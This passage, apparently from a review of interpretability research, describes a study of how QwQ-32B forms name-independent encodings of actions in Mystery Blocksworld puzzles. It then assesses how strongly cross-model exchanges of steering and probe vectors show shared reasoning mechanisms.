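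Blocksworld is a planning puzzle in which a model rearranges blocks with four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules but gives everything a misleading name. For example, "pick up" might become "attack". *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) studied how QwQ-32B handles the renamed puzzles. QwQ-32B solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles and 35% of those with one set of misleading names.

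Kharlapenko and colleagues made 15 sets of action names for the same 300 puzzles and recorded the hidden states for each action throughout QwQ's traces. Early on, "attack" and "illuminate" had quite different hidden states even where both meant "pick up". As the trace went on, hidden states for the same action grew more alike, until their similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, while those for different actions moved apart. They call these changing encodings *fluid*.

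One experiment tested whether the new encodings help by mixing encodings from late in successful traces into early parts of traces for new puzzles. The largest average gain in accuracy, 1.8 percentage points, came from adding encodings averaged over all the sets of names at layer 20. Random vectors at the same layer lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. The gains are small, and only three of the eight conditions with real encodings were statistically significant, before correcting for multiple tests. In an exploratory test, giving each action another action's encoding also helped in later layers.

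In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the hidden states for the renamed words with averaged encodings. QwQ did better when each word got the encoding of the right action than when the encodings were shuffled. In another, subtracting the right encodings lowered performance by about 2.9 points more than subtracting shuffled ones. These results make it fairly likely that QwQ uses an encoding of "pick up" that doesn't depend on the word used for it.

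Qwen2.5-32B, QwQ's base model, solved none of the renamed puzzles. But when it read QwQ's traces, it developed similar encodings, though slightly more slowly. The encodings therefore seem to come from reading a long text in which "attack" is used like "pick up", and QwQ's advantage is that it can write such a text.

Four other models, from the Qwen, Llama and Seed families, followed much the same course, again levelling off at around 7,000 tokens. One of them, an R1-trained Qwen model, did so even though it solved only 8% of the puzzles. The researchers compared each model only with itself under different names, and they did not try QwQ's encoding of "pick up" in any other model.

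### How much the exchanges establish

The results become weaker as the systems become less closely related. QwQ can use the same encoding under many names, and vectors for particular types of reasoning step work between some base models and their descendants. Between separately trained models of different sizes, the clearest success is a direction that starts step-by-step reasoning. Between model families, the best-supported successful exchange involves refusal. Decoding adds little evidence, since the probes for success that Usama and Chang moved between models did only slightly better than chance.

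The evidence supports at most the claim that many models share directions that trigger a broad way of responding, and that a linear conversion can often carry these directions from one model to another. Within a model family, writing out a solution step by step is one of those ways of responding. Reinforcement learning also seems to preserve many of a base model's mechanisms for mathematical steps, at least in the one series of models where researchers have tested this.

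None of these experiments moved an intermediate result, such as the 47 in the chain of updates, between models from different families. They therefore don't show whether these models share the mechanism that gets from one written step to the next or only the signal to start writing.
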